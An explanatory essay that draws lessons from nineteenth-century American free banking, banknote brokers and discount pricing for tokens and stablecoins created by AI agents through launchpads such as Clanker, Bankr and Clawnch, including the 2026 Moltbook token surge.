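# What nineteenth-century free banking teaches about private currencies issued by AI agents

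## What was a private banknote, and how does a token differ from it?

A private banknote was a bank's printed promise to pay the bearer a fixed sum in coin on demand. From the 1780s until the Civil War, these notes were the everyday paper money of the United States. Each bank issued notes under its own name. By 1860, about 1,300 banks had between 8,000 and 10,000 different notes in circulation, according to *The Extent of the Market for Early American Bank Notes* (Bodenhorn 2023). Anyone offered an unfamiliar note had to judge whether the bank would pay and how hard it would be to collect.

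Private currencies have since come back in digital form. A token is a transferable unit on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party keeps. Creating one now takes minutes and costs almost nothing, and AI agents can do it. These agents are programs built on an AI model that pursue a task over many steps and can take actions such as making payments. Writers at the Federal Reserve have already gone back to the old notes for guidance on digital money. Fessenden (2018) did so in *When Banking Was 'Free'*, with cryptocurrencies in mind, and Carlson (2026) in *A brief history of bank notes in the United States*, with dollar-backed tokens in mind. Banks that issued notes made a quite specific promise to the holder, so how much of that guidance applies to a token launched by an AI agent depends on what the token's holder is promised.

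### The life of a note

Gold and silver coin, known as specie, was scarce in the early United States. Between 1793 and 1820 the Mint struck less than $11 million in silver and $7.5 million in gold, for an economy that produced about $350 million a year. People made do with banknotes and with worn and clipped coins, many of them foreign.

Banks usually put their notes into circulation by lending them. A borrower signed a promissory note, a promise to repay the bank by a certain date, and the bank gave the borrower its own banknotes in return. Weber (2014), in *The Efficiency of Private E-Money-Like Systems*, likens this to a modern bank lending by crediting the borrower's account. Both the promissory note and the banknotes were promises to pay, but only the promissory note paid interest.

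The borrower then spent the notes, the seller spent them again, and near the bank few people had any reason to ask for coin. Richard Hildreth, writing in 1840, called a banknote "a title deed to a certain amount of coin, at a certain place". A note's value depended on the place. At the bank's own counter, a one-dollar note was worth one dollar in coin, its face value, or par. Hildreth observed that people in Boston accepted a Boston note just as they did coin, but did not accept a Philadelphia note at all.

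Suppose a canal-boat passenger carries the note anyway and offers it to a shopkeeper far from the bank that issued it. The shopkeeper looks the bank up in a note reporter, a periodical that listed the going price of each bank's notes and described known counterfeits. He then accepts the note at a discount, meaning for somewhat less than its face value. Dwyer's *Wildcat Banking, Banking Panics, and Free Banking in the United States* gives the example of Indiana notes quoted in New York at a discount of 1.5 percent, so that $100 in notes fetched $98.50 in specie.

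City merchants who had accumulated notes from distant banks would send a clerk around the local note brokers to find the best price. The broker who bought the notes sent an agent to the issuing bank to exchange them for their full face value in coin. The broker's margin had to cover the journey, the wait, and the chance that the bank would fail before the agent arrived.

That last step is redemption, which Carlson distinguishes from exchange. In a redemption, the issuer or a bank acting as its agent pays the note's face value because it is obliged to, whereas in an exchange the two parties agree on a price. The shopkeeper and the broker were both exchanging notes, and they could do so at close to par only because someone could eventually redeem them.

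The whole cycle was fairly quick. Some observers at the time thought a country bank's notes stayed out for about 40 days, and New York's bank commissioners put the figure at 90. Most notes did not travel far either. Bodenhorn used reports from 17 Pennsylvania banks, which listed whose notes they were holding in March 1842, to estimate that the odds of finding a given bank's notes were about even at 50 miles and below one in ten at 200 miles. The pattern is similar in the ledger of Samuel Gorham, a Connecticut grocer who dealt in notes on the side. It lists 483 notes from 85 banks, and the median distance to the place of issue was about 70 miles.

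A snapshot could miss distant notes if banks got rid of them quickly, but Bodenhorn finds that some Indiana bankers let such notes pile up before sending them off, which makes it less likely that many were missed. So some notes did make the long trip home through a broker, but a person buying groceries would not typically have dealt with one.

### What stood behind the note

Dwyer sets out the accounts of an imaginary bank with $100,000 in assets:

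| What the bank owned | Amount | Who had a claim on it | Amount |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Bonds deposited with the state | $50,000 | Holders of its notes | $50,000 |
| Loans to its own stockholders | $15,000 | Stockholders (capital) | $50,000 |
| Specie | $5,000 | | |
| Other loans | $30,000 | | |
| **Total** | **$100,000** | **Total** | **$100,000** |

Capital is the stockholders' own stake. They had committed $50,000 but had paid in only $35,000, and the $15,000 they still owed is listed as "loans to stockholders." With the $50,000 raised by issuing notes, the bank had $85,000 to use. It put $50,000 into bonds and $30,000 into loans, and kept $5,000 in the vault.

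The vault therefore held ten cents in coin for every dollar of notes. That was plenty on an ordinary day, when only a few holders came to redeem their notes. If all the holders came at once, the bank would have to call in loans or sell bonds, which took time, so even a bank with good assets could fail to pay on demand.

The bank earned interest on its bonds and loans but paid none on its notes, so it profited for as long as a note stayed in circulation. It profited more if its notes were hard to return for redemption. Wildcat banks were set up to exploit this by issuing notes that they did not intend, or were unable, to redeem.

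### Two meanings of "free banking"

Dwyer's example is a free bank in the American sense. Eighteen states, beginning with Michigan in 1837, passed laws that let anyone open a note-issuing bank without the legislature's permission. The founders had to raise a minimum amount of capital, deposit approved bonds with the state as security for their notes, and redeem those notes on demand for gold or silver coin at face value. "Free" meant free entry, as Fessenden points out, and the banks were regulated.

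Weber calculates that more than 60 percent of the American banks that existed before 1863 operated under individual charters rather than free banking laws. Each charter was a separate act of a state legislature that named the bank and set its terms. The Pennsylvania banks in Bodenhorn's figures for 1842 were chartered banks, because Pennsylvania did not adopt free banking until 1860.

Economists also use "free banking" more broadly, for any system in which private banks compete to issue notes. Scotland had free banking in this sense without passing an American-style law, and Pennsylvania's chartered banks would count too. It helps to know which sense a writer means, because a failure rate for Indiana's free banks does not apply to private banknotes in general.

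### How a token comes into being

A launchpad is a service that creates a token and opens a market for it on request. One launchpad is Clanker, whose tokens trade on the Base blockchain. Base's developer guide describes Clanker as an AI-driven tool that people use by tagging it on Farcaster, a social network. No borrower is involved, and nobody needs to put up capital or deposit a bond.

Clanker's *Legacy Deployments* lists the steps for earlier versions of the service. The software creates 100 billion units of a new token, and nobody can create more afterward. In the later of these versions, the person who requested the token may lock up to 30 percent of the units in a vault for at least 30 days. The software puts the rest in a pool that pairs the token with WETH, a tradable version of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

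A pool holds two assets, and anyone can take one by paying in the other. A formula, rather than a broker, sets the price from the balances in the pool, so each purchase raises the token's price for the next buyer and each sale lowers it for the next seller.

The arithmetic is worth doing once. In Clanker's earlier design the pool started with tokens and no WETH, and the starting price valued the full supply at 10 WETH. Let *T* be the number of tokens left in the pool, in billions, and *W* the amount of WETH that buyers have paid in. Leaving aside fees and the vault, the standard pool formula comes down to:

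*T* × (*W* + 10) = 1,000

The price of a billion tokens is (*W* + 10) ÷ *T*, where *W* is the amount of WETH in the pool and *T* is the number of tokens in it, in billions. At the start, the pool holds 100 billion tokens and the price is 0.1 WETH. Once buyers have paid in 10 WETH, they hold 50 billion tokens and the price is 0.4 WETH. At that price, the full supply appears to be worth 40 WETH, but the pool contains only 10. If every holder then sells, the first half of the tokens sold will fetch about 6.7 WETH and the second half about 3.3.

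This resembles a bank run in that people who act early do better. But Dwyer's bank would pay each person in the queue the full face value until its coin ran out, while the pool pays each seller less than the one before and never owes anyone a particular amount.

People who supply a pool on Uniswap, the exchange software that Clanker uses, can ordinarily earn fees on its trades and withdraw what they put in, according to Uniswap Labs' *High Level Message Flow*. Clanker locks its position in the pool permanently, so a token's creator can't withdraw the WETH but can still sell tokens. The current version of Clanker lets creators make the first purchase, with no upper limit, and by default sends all of the trading fees paid out as rewards to the creator's wallet. A banker made money while notes stayed in circulation and lost the use of that money when they came back, whereas a token's creator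 collects fees whether people buy or sell.

### What a holder can demand

Tokens fall into three kinds according to what the holder can require of the issuer.

Some tokens, called stablecoins, are claims to a fixed sum of money. USDC, for example, aims to be worth one dollar. The U.S. *GENIUS Act* (2025) defines a payment stablecoin partly by the issuer's obligation to convert, redeem or repurchase it for a fixed amount. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the act requires issuers to hold at least one dollar of permitted reserves for every dollar of stablecoins. The permitted assets are mostly cash, bank deposits and short-dated government debt.

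Carlson notes that usually only authorized agents can redeem a stablecoin with its issuer, so other holders sell in the market, and an agent can buy there when the price falls below a dollar and redeem at par. These agents do roughly the job that note brokers once did. The first holder of a stablecoin pays for it in advance, whereas banks issued notes by making loans.

Other tokens are claims on a service. Venice, a company that sells access to AI models, has one called DIEM. Venice says that a holder who stakes a DIEM, meaning locks it in the company's system, receives one dollar of computing credit per day for as long as it stays there. Unused credit expires at midnight, Coordinated Universal Time. The token can trade at any price, and the holder has no right under this arrangement to redeem it for a dollar or any other sum of money.

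DIEM's value therefore depends on how long Venice keeps providing the service and on how much a dollar of credit buys at the prices Venice sets. Someone who expected the credits to stop after a year and had no hope of reselling would be unwise to pay more than $365. Buyers have to judge the issuer, as people who accepted banknotes did, but they are judging the company's future business rather than the coin in its vault.

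The remaining kind carries no promise, and a standard Clanker token is an example. The creator chooses a name, a ticker symbol, an image, a fee arrangement, a pool, and perhaps a vault and a first purchase. None of Clanker's settings provides for redemption, a reserve, or a claim on the creator. A holder can sell into the pool at the price set by the pool's formula, which in Carlson's terms is an exchange without redemption. The creator therefore breaks no promise to redeem even if the price falls by 99 percent.

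Banknotes resemble stablecoins, but most tokens that AI agents launch promise nothing, so each lesson from the nineteenth century has to be tested against the kind of token in question. Weber made a similar distinction when comparing banknotes with electronic money, and left out Bitcoin because it has no issuer and so is nobody's liability. A Clanker token differs from Bitcoin in that somebody created it and may earn fees from it every day, but that person owes the holders nothing. The old note market's term "discount" doesn't fit such a token, because a discount is a distance below par and a token that nobody has promised to redeem has no par.

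## Are AI agents already issuing currencies?

AI agents already launch tokens, probably in large numbers, but almost none of those tokens work as currencies. People and programs trade them, while the payment systems built for agents run on stablecoins. It is harder to tell how many launches agents decided on themselves, because the steps are much the same whether an agent or a person made the decision.

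### From a sentence to a market

A person can launch a token by typing one sentence into a chat with Bankr, an AI agent that trades and creates tokens. Bankr's *How Do I Launch a Token?* gives the example "launch a token called FROG". People can also tag Bankr's account on X, and other programs can launch a token with one command. Bankr pays the blockchain's transaction fee, and an ordinary account can launch up to 50 tokens a day.

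Clawnch, for example, is a launchpad built on top of Clanker. Base's *Clawnch Plugin* is a set of instructions for AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. When a user asks for a token called Cool Project, the assistant looks up the address of the user's wallet (the account that holds their tokens) and confirms the new token's name and ticker. It sends these details to Clawnch, which returns an unsigned transaction. The assistant then shows the user the terms and a link to approve it.

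Once the user approves, the transaction goes to Clanker's factory contract, a program stored on the blockchain. According to Clanker's *v4*, the factory creates the token, opens a trading pool and has the new tokens placed in it. Those tokens are the pool's first liquidity, the stock that buyers trade against, and anyone can then buy them.

The creator and the launchpad share the trading fees. Clawnch gives the creator 80 percent and keeps 20 percent. Trades in Bankr's tokens carry a 1.2 percent fee, of which the creator gets 95 percent, so a $1,000 trade earns the creator $11.40. Unless the creator opts out, Bankr also sets aside 15 percent of the token's supply for them and releases it over two years. Bankr suggests spending the fees on the agent's own AI computing, which it calls a "Self-Funding Loop".

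Base instructs assistants never to start a launch that the user didn't ask for. Other services have no approval step. In Clawnch SOL's *Agent Skills*, an agent posts a token's details on a social network with the trigger "!clawnch". A scanner checks for such posts every minute and launches the token on Solana, another blockchain. ClawPump accepts the details in a web request and pays out 65 percent of the trading fees. Metaplex can send a creator's fees directly to an agent's wallet. Any software that can post a message or send a web request can therefore issue a token without a person approving that particular launch.

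### The Moltbook surge

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) traces the boom in AI agent tokens to October 2024, when Virtuals Protocol, a launchpad for AI agents, began issuing tokens tied to them. The tokens' combined market value peaked in January 2025 and fell by 88 to 99 percent by the middle of the year.

The next boom came with Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum meant only for AI agents, which opened on January 28, 2026. On February 2, people and agents created 21,870 tokens through Clanker, then a record, according to The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral*. That is more than twice the number of different banknotes that circulated in the United States in 1860. Clawnch, a new service, had launched over 8,600 tokens by February 3. Agents had earned more than $1.3 million in fees from those tokens, an average of about $150 per token.

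MOLT, a token named after the forum, led trading for most of those days. Its market value peaked at $93 million and was $25.7 million on February 3. Holders as a group could never have sold their tokens for anything near $93 million because of how these pools set prices. The Defiant could not establish whether Moltbook was involved with the token.

These numbers count tokens created through particular services, whether agents or people launched them. Clanker also has a web page where a person can connect a wallet, fill in a form and create a token without AI. The three most traded Clanker tokens on February 3 all alluded to Moltbook or to OpenClaw, the software behind most of Moltbook's agents, but people following the trend could have launched them.

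By late 2026 Clanker accounted for a small share of token launches. The *Token Safety Report* (2026), from the security firm Dedaub, analyzed 161,427 tokens on four blockchains for the week of November 23 to 29. About 1,750 of them came from Clanker, or 250 a day. If the report covered nearly all of the week's launches, Clanker's pace had fallen to about 1 percent of its February peak.

Another 6,671 came from Doppler, the system through which Bankr launches its tokens, and 70 came from Virtuals. Together, the three supplied about 5 percent of the week's tokens. Agents may well use other launchpads too, and Dedaub's figures leave out Solana. The figures also don't separate launches by AI from those by people, so there is no reliable count of agent-launched tokens for late 2026.

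### How much of this was the agents' own doing?

Blockchain records can't establish whether AI agents are already issuing currencies, because they don't show whether a person, an organization or an automated agent controls a wallet. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of token launches on the Solana launchpad Pump.fun, therefore had to treat each wallet as a creator.

Heavy, repeated issuance doesn't prove that an AI is the issuer. *Names without information* (2026) examined 458,174 tokens created on a BNB Chain launchpad between February and June 2026. The study grouped their creators into 9,139 operators by tracing the money that first funded each creator's wallet. That averages about 50 tokens per operator in five months, which a person could issue by hand or with a simple script, without any AI.

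Moltbook offers better evidence because its agents have a rhythm. An OpenClaw agent wakes at set intervals, typically every four hours or more, looks at the forum, decides whether to post, and goes dormant again. Its developers call this the heartbeat. A person who tells the agent to post right now breaks the pattern. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, a study from Tsinghua University, used this to separate the two kinds of activity. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

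*coefficient of variation* = *standard deviation of the gaps between posts* ÷ *average gap*

Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours between its posts, and another leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. Both average four hours, but the first agent's score is about 0.2 and the second's is above 1. Li took a score below 0.5 as a sign that an agent was running on its own schedule, and a score above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting it.

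Of the 7,807 authors with at least three posts, 26.5 percent fell on the autonomous side and 36.8 percent on the human side, with the rest in between. Li then looked for the first author to raise each of six topics that had made Moltbook famous, including machine consciousness and cryptocurrency promotion. None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. The agent that started the cryptocurrency promotion, on January 29, had a score above 2.

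A security breach that took the forum offline for about 44 hours provided a further check, because owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li interprets this as a sign that people who were actively steering their agents hurried back.

The study provides good evidence that people were behind much of what went viral, but the test is weak for any single agent. An author with three posts has only two gaps between posts to measure. A person could also set a script to promote a coin every four hours, and the script would look autonomous. The outage left a long gap in the record of any agent that posted before and after it, which would raise that agent's score unless Li's calculation excluded such gaps.

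Li's results also concern posts rather than token launches. In a cluster of 156 technical posts about something called "CLAW Mint", 64 percent counted as autonomous, which weakly suggests that some regularly timed agents were posting about tokens. Clawnch's public records give an agent's name and a launch time for each token, so researchers could try the same test on agents that launch tokens repeatedly.

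### Who decides, who launches and who manages

*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies blockchain agents as assistive, semi-automatic or automatic. A single label can mislead for tokens, because one party may decide to create a token while another launches it or later manages it. The cases below run roughly from least to most autonomous.

| Case | Who decided | Who launched | Who manages the token |
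|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks Bankr for a FROG token | That person | Bankr, on request | That person, if anyone |
| CLAWD | A person other than the agent's creator | The same person | Partly the agent |
| A token launched by a Moltbook post | The agent or its owner, often unclear which | The agent's post triggers Clawnch | Whoever controls the wallet |
| A fully autonomous issuer | The agent | The agent | The agent |

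The CLAWD token shows how easy it is to misidentify a token's issuer. In late January, The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Deployers Rally as CLAWD Surges* credited Austin Griffith, a member of the Ethereum Foundation, with launching it. Griffith had created an AI agent of that name, but he later wrote that neither he nor the agent had deployed the token. Somebody else had deployed it a day after the agent appeared and had directed all the trading fees to the agent.

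The agent did not issue this currency-like token, but it later helped manage it and collected the income from it. The agent writes and deploys contracts, and it was designing a game in which holders would stake CLAWD tokens for the right to choose its profile picture.

It is less clear whether agents themselves decided on the Moltbook launches. According to Base, agents registered with Clawnch must sign a cryptographic challenge before they launch a token. The signature proves that someone or something used the agent's key, but not whether the agent acted on its own judgment or on its owner's instruction. Some posts lack even this signature and appear in Clawnch's records under an anonymous label.

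Bankr's Token Strategist add-on gives an agent more autonomy by letting it assess an idea for a token, set up the fee split and launch the token. Even then, a person may have installed the add-on and set the goal of making money, leaving the agent to choose the token.

None of the launches that The Defiant and Base describe is a confirmed case of a fully autonomous issuer. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) argues that everything an agent does still depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. That is probably too strong for tokens because, as Xu also points out, any person or software can generate a pair of keys and open a blockchain wallet without permission. But somebody still has to supply the agent's computing power, at least until its trading fees cover the bill.

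### A currency designed for agents

Most tokens launched by AI agents are not designed as money. *ClawCoin*, a 2026 paper by Li, Zhang and colleagues at Virginia Tech, proposes a token that is, though people rather than agents designed it. Its value would follow the price of AI computing, which is an agent's main running cost. Providers sell computing at changing dollar prices, so an agent with $100 can't be sure how much work that will pay for next month.

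The index behind ClawCoin covers a basket of AI models. For each model it takes the median price across providers, and it then combines these medians into a weighted average. A smoothing formula and a cap limit how far the published figure can move in one period. The amount that a holder can redeem for one ClawCoin is:

*redemption value in dollars* = *index now* ÷ *index at the start*

A coin issued at $1 is eventually redeemable for $1.20 if computing becomes 20 percent more expensive, and is worth 80 cents if computing becomes 20 percent cheaper. Either way, it buys roughly the same amount of computing as before.

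A vault run by blockchain contracts would hold the coin's reserves in a dollar stablecoin such as USDC and pay redemptions from them. No bank or AI company backs the coin. Holders would have to trust the stablecoin's issuer, the group that reports the index, and the people who can vote to change the vault's rules.

ClawCoin is much closer to a banknote than a Clanker token is, because it has reserves and a promise of redemption. Unlike a banknote issuer, however, its vault owes more dollars when computing prices rise. Suppose the vault holds $110 against coins worth $100. If the index rises by 20 percent, the vault owes $120 and still has only $110. It would then queue redemptions instead of paying them at once.

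Li and colleagues tested a prototype on a local blockchain, using made-up price movements and a small group of agents that all used the same AI model. The agents completed 92.7 percent of their workflows when they paid each other in ClawCoin and 81.5 percent when they used USDC. In a market of eight agents that ran for 500 rounds, six stayed solvent with ClawCoin and four with USDC. In the harshest of three redemption tests, where prices kept rising and reserves grew slowly, the vault paused, and holders got only 61 percent of their redemptions paid within the time limit.

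These results don't clearly show that agents need their own currency. The ClawCoin runs had a contract that enforced budgets and another that canceled a whole chain of payments if one failed. The USDC runs had neither, although a programmer could write both for USDC, which is also a token on a blockchain. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better payment software rather than the new unit. The researchers have not yet tested ClawCoin in live use.

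### What agents pay with

For now, payment systems built for agents mostly move dollars. The best-known example in the ClawCoin paper is x402, a Coinbase system that builds stablecoin payments into ordinary web requests. Li and colleagues report that it processed millions of transactions between agents within months of launch.

An agent's own token typically helps pay its bills through trading fees. Each trade in the token generates a fee, and the agent or its owner can spend the proceeds on computing. On Bankr, the fees arrive partly in the new token and partly in the asset paired with it in the trading pool, usually wrapped ether. The computing provider doesn't need to accept the agent's token.

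These tokens have a few uses besides trading, and CLAWNCH probably comes closest to a means of payment. Base reproduces a record that lists the token's date as January 31, 2026, its agent name as CLAWNCH, and its description as "Built for agents, by agents". Anyone launching a new token through Clawnch can destroy one million CLAWNCH to reserve 1 percent of the new token's supply for themselves, or ten million to reserve 10 percent. This is in effect a price in CLAWNCH for something a customer might want, but nobody receives the CLAWNCH to spend again, and the customer gets only a share of another token.

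## How did people put a price on the risk of a banknote's issuer?

A shopkeeper who accepted a banknote relied on a bank's promise to pay coin for it, much as an AI agent that accepts USDC relies on a company's promise to pay a dollar. For most of the free banking era, he could look up note brokers' prices for the note in print. Economists have used these old quotes to study how the market judged banks, and found that it did so fairly well, at least for notes that had traveled. But most notes stayed near home, where people took them at par and got no discount to make up for the risk.

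### Brokers and their lists

The trade in banknotes is almost as old as American banking. In 1786, when the country had three banks, Jacob Reed advertised from Burling Slip in New York that he gave cash for Philadelphia notes "at a moderate discount". Dillistin, in *Bank note reporters and counterfeit detectors*, thinks Reed was probably the first broker in the city to deal in them. Many later brokers also sold lottery tickets, and some used one business to promote the other. In 1815 B. Jansen, who kept a lottery and exchange office on Chatham Street, offered customers a premium on out-of-town notes if they spent them on tickets.

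Price lists for banknotes first appeared in newspapers. One of the earliest regular lists started in *The American*, a New York paper, in July 1819. It was printed every Wednesday and Saturday, and Martin Lee, a Wall Street broker, corrected it the day before each printing. Within a year or so, newspapers throughout the country carried similar tables. Several prominent brokers later published their own note reporters, weekly or twice a month, with prices for the notes of nearly every bank in the United States and Canada.

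The people who compiled the lists often bought the notes themselves, so they had a reason to quote low prices. Banks could also gain from low prices. Some in Maryland sent agents to buy back their own notes at a discount, cancelling a dollar of debt for less than a dollar. Competition limited underpricing, since a large city might have a dozen brokers. Bodenhorn adds that quotes from different publications usually agreed closely, with correlations above 0.90, but they would also have agreed if publishers copied one another. Nobody knows how often brokers paid the printed price.

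Information also got worse with distance. In 1819 a newspaper in a western territory searched for weeks without finding the value of the Ohio notes arriving there. Eventually a man from Ohio rated the banks for the paper's readers, listing seven as good, five as decent, four as middling, and four as "good for nothing".

Merchants and banks subscribed to the reporters for both the prices and the descriptions of fakes. One contemporary writer estimated that nearly 4,000 kinds of fraudulent notes were in circulation, of which only a little over 200 were engraved imitations of real notes. Most of the others were altered notes of failed banks. A forger could get these for almost nothing, erase the bank's name and print in the name of a sound one. For example, a two-dollar note of the Central Bank of Tennessee, with its picture of wagons loaded with cotton, became a note of the Central Bank of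 Hightstown, New Jersey. Reporters advised readers to hold a suspect note up to the light, because the paper was thinner where the forger had scraped it.

Households had less reason than brokers to keep up with hundreds of banks. A family held only a few notes at a time, so the effort would have outweighed the likely savings. A broker held many notes and could spread the effort over all of them.

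### What went into a discount

A simple formula puts together the three things that a broker's margin had to cover, which were the journey, the wait and the chance that the bank would fail:

*P* = [(1 − *p*) + *pR*] ÷ (1 + *rT*) − *k*

*P* is the most the broker can afford to pay for each dollar of face value. *p* is the chance that the bank fails before redemption, and *R* is the share of face value that holders recover if it does. *r* is the yearly interest rate, *T* is the time to redemption in years, and *k* is the cost of the trip as a share of face value.

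If a bank has a 2 percent chance of failing before a one-dollar note reaches it, and its noteholders would then recover 75 cents on the dollar, the note will bring in an average of 0.98 + (0.02 × 0.75) dollars, or 99.5 cents. If redemption takes a month and the annual interest rate is 6 percent, dividing by 1.005 gives a present value of 99.0 cents. Subtracting half a cent for the trip to redeem the note leaves 98.5 cents, a discount of about 1.5 percent.

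For small numbers, the discount is roughly *p*(1 − *R*) + *rT* + *k*. In this example, the risk of failure, the interest and the trip each add about half a percentage point. If the chance of failure rises to 10 percent, the first term grows to 2.5 points and the discount rises to about 3.5 percent.

These illustrations assume rather shaky banks. A bank with a 2 percent chance of failing each month has a more than one in five chance of failing within a year. For a sound bank, almost all of the discount would have reflected interest and travel costs.

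In 1817 an English traveler, Henry Fearon, bought Cincinnati notes in Pittsburgh at a discount of 5 percent and Louisville notes at 7.5 percent. People thought the Louisville banks just as safe, he wrote, but Louisville was 150 miles farther away. The extra round trip would take 15 days at 20 miles a day, and 15 days' interest at 6 percent a year comes to only a quarter of a percentage point. Most of the difference must therefore have been the cost of the trip or the broker's profit. Notes of unchartered or disreputable banks, sold at similar distances from home, were discounted by 10 to 40 percent.

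The cost of the trip also depended on who was buying the note. Fearon reckoned that he could nearly have paid his way across America by buying, in each town, the notes of the town he was going to next. A merchant with a debt to settle in Louisville would pay more for Louisville notes than a broker who had to send someone there to redeem them. This kind of demand, which the formula leaves out, helps explain why a Pittsburgh note in Philadelphia and a Philadelphia note in Pittsburgh could trade at different discounts. A writer in 1817 warned that the rates quoted in New York for the notes of good banks reflected "the course of trade" more than the notes' worth.

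The law could also add to the cost. In 1818 Maryland made it illegal to trade the state's banknotes below face value. According to Dillistin, brokers kept doing it and charged extra for the risk of getting caught.

Sudden changes in a note's discount show the issuer's risk most clearly. Carlson charts the Philadelphia discounts on two banks' notes. The discount on notes of the Bank of Utica, in New York State, stayed close to half a percent and never went above 1.25. The discount on the Michigan Insurance Company's notes jumped from 6 percent to 25 in July 1845 and was back at 6 by October. Michigan's distance from Philadelphia hadn't changed, so travel can't explain that swing. The discount then drifted down to about 1.5 percent, apart from a few months at 10 percent during the financial crisis of 1857.

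A reader couldn't tell from a quote how likely a bank was to fail. If interest and travel made up one point of that 25 percent discount, the other 24 points were the expected loss. This could mean a 96 percent chance of losing a quarter of the money or a 32 percent chance of losing three-quarters of it. A broker buying many different notes needed to know only the expected loss, but someone whose savings were all in one bank's notes would have wanted to know which of these risks they faced.

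The same arithmetic works for a stablecoin, which can be redeemed much faster and without travel, but limits on who can redeem it still affect its price. Carlson cites research by Ma, Zeng and Zhang, who found that USDC, which many agents can redeem, stays closer to a dollar than USDT, which only a few can. The formula doesn't apply to a standard Clanker token because nobody has promised to redeem it, so a buyer can only guess what the next buyer will pay.

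### Did the quotes track the risk?

In March 1842 a Philadelphia reporter quoted notes from two towns in central Pennsylvania, Lewistown and Williamsport, at a 50 percent discount. The discount was 2 percent for notes from Rochester, New York, and 12.5 percent for notes from Cincinnati. Bodenhorn gives these examples in *The Extent of the Market for Early American Banknotes*, the journal version of the 2023 study, to show how loosely discounts followed distance. Something besides distance clearly affected the discounts, but a few examples aren't enough to show that it was a sound judgment of risk.

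Gorton (1991), in *The Enforceability of Private Money Contracts, Market Efficiency, and Technological Change*, compared monthly prices from 1838 to 1859 for the notes of all banks in North America with the time and cost of travel from Philadelphia, which he estimated from travelers' guides of the period. Railroads were changing both quickly. Between 1836 and 1862, the trip from Philadelphia to Boston shrank by 65 percent, to 14 hours. Travel costs explained only part of the variation in discounts. Brokers also charged a premium for default risk, which differed between banks and rose and fell with the business cycle.

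Gorton concluded that the market priced risk accurately and that systematic wildcat banking was therefore impossible. The second claim is harder to accept in full, because a bank that means to cheat can still profit by passing its notes to people who don't check prices, even if well-informed brokers would pay little for them.

*Pricing free bank notes* (Gorton, 1999) uses a model that doesn't require separate guesses about the chance of failure and the recovery. The model uses the theory of options, which are contracts whose payoff depends on an asset's later value. A noteholder gets the full dollar if the bank's assets are worth enough when the note arrives, and otherwise gets a share of what is left. The discount should therefore be larger for a bank with more debt relative to its assets. It should also be larger for a note that has farther to travel, because a longer trip costs more and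 gives the bank more time to fail.

The risk of a new bank was hard to judge because nobody had yet seen it redeem its notes. Gorton (1996), in *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Note Markets*, studied banks that first issued notes between 1838 and 1860. Their notes traded at larger discounts than those of otherwise similar banks with a track record.

The larger discount on a new bank's notes gave brokers good reason to test the bank by sending its notes back early. Suppose it costs one cent on the dollar, including interest, to return a note to its bank for payment. A broker who buys an established bank's note for 98.5 cents makes half a cent. If a new bank's note costs 96 cents, the broker makes three cents if the bank pays. Gorton reports in the working paper *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Debt Markets* that discounts shrank for banks that kept paying. The telegraph and the railroad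 made the market's information about banks more precise.

By then the bank had a reputation to lose, and Gorton argues that this is why banks did not generally issue more notes than they could redeem. His explanation is plausible as long as the reputation was worth more to the owners than the profit from one last, oversized issue.

Jaremski (2011), in *Bank-Specific Default Risk in the Pricing of Bank Note Discounts*, asked why banknotes made up the largest part of the money supply even though losses on them ran as high as 5 percent in some years. Jaremski tracked the discounts on each bank's notes over time, as quoted in New York and Philadelphia. The discounts responded almost entirely to things that made a bank more likely to default: suspensions of payment in coin, falling bond prices and poorly diversified assets. Jaremski concludes that the market protected noteholders by pricing each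 bank's risk.

Jaremski tracked bond prices with a simple average of 16 bonds, as Ursinus College economists Deacle and Economopoulos later pointed out. That average can't show whether brokers considered which bonds a particular bank held.

Better evidence of foresight comes from an earlier study by Bodenhorn (1998), which used a monthly note reporter from 1838 to 1843. The discount on an established bank's notes could start to widen up to two years before the bank failed. A merchant who followed the quotes would have had plenty of time to get rid of the notes. If a troubled bank improved its assets, the discount narrowed again.

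### Illinois in 1861

The quotes were least reliable in a crisis, when holders needed them most. *A Case Study in Banknote Pricing During Financial Chaos* (Deacle and Economopoulos, 2024) follows more than 100 free banks in Illinois through the first months of the Civil War. Southern bonds usually made up over 42 percent of the security banks had deposited with the state auditor, but some banks held only southern bonds and others only northern ones. Newspapers printed each bank's bond holdings, so readers could work out which bonds backed a note.

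Southern bonds collapsed after the attack on Fort Sumter on April 12. Two weeks later more than 500 Chicago merchants and seven private banks agreed to go on accepting the notes of 75 banks at the usual rates. By mid-May the merchants had found out that the bankers were keeping the notes secured by northern bonds and paying out the ones secured by southern bonds. The merchants gave up on the agreement and let prices float.

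For a while, the notes had no settled price. A group of railroad executives published a list that sorted the notes of 68 banks into six price classes, but the *Chicago Daily Tribune* heard that brokers were paying 10 percent below the list in the morning and 20 percent below by evening. On June 19, Wright Brothers, a firm of private bankers, began publishing prices for the notes of more than 100 banks at least once a week and promised to match any other offer.

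Deacle and Economopoulos compared these prices with the value of each bank's bonds. In early April the average note was worth about 94.5 cents, by their estimate, and was backed by about 96 cents in bonds. On June 19 the bonds were worth 69.6 cents and the note 51.4 cents.

The formula gives a rough check on whether that price was fair. In the worst case, every bank was certain to fail and noteholders would get nothing but the bonds. If that took six months, interest at 6 percent would reduce 69.6 cents to 67.6. E. I. Tinkham, a Chicago banker, was offering to exchange some banks' notes for their bonds and sell the bonds, for a commission of 2 percent of face value. Subtracting that commission leaves about 65.6 cents, 14 cents more than Wright Brothers' average price.

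A similar service in Springfield published what holders of 16 banks' notes had received, which was about 14 cents more than the average published price that month. Those 16 banks may have been better than average, and anyone who bought notes in June 1861 took the risk that the war would drive bond prices down further. Even so, holders who could wait probably did much better than those who had to sell.

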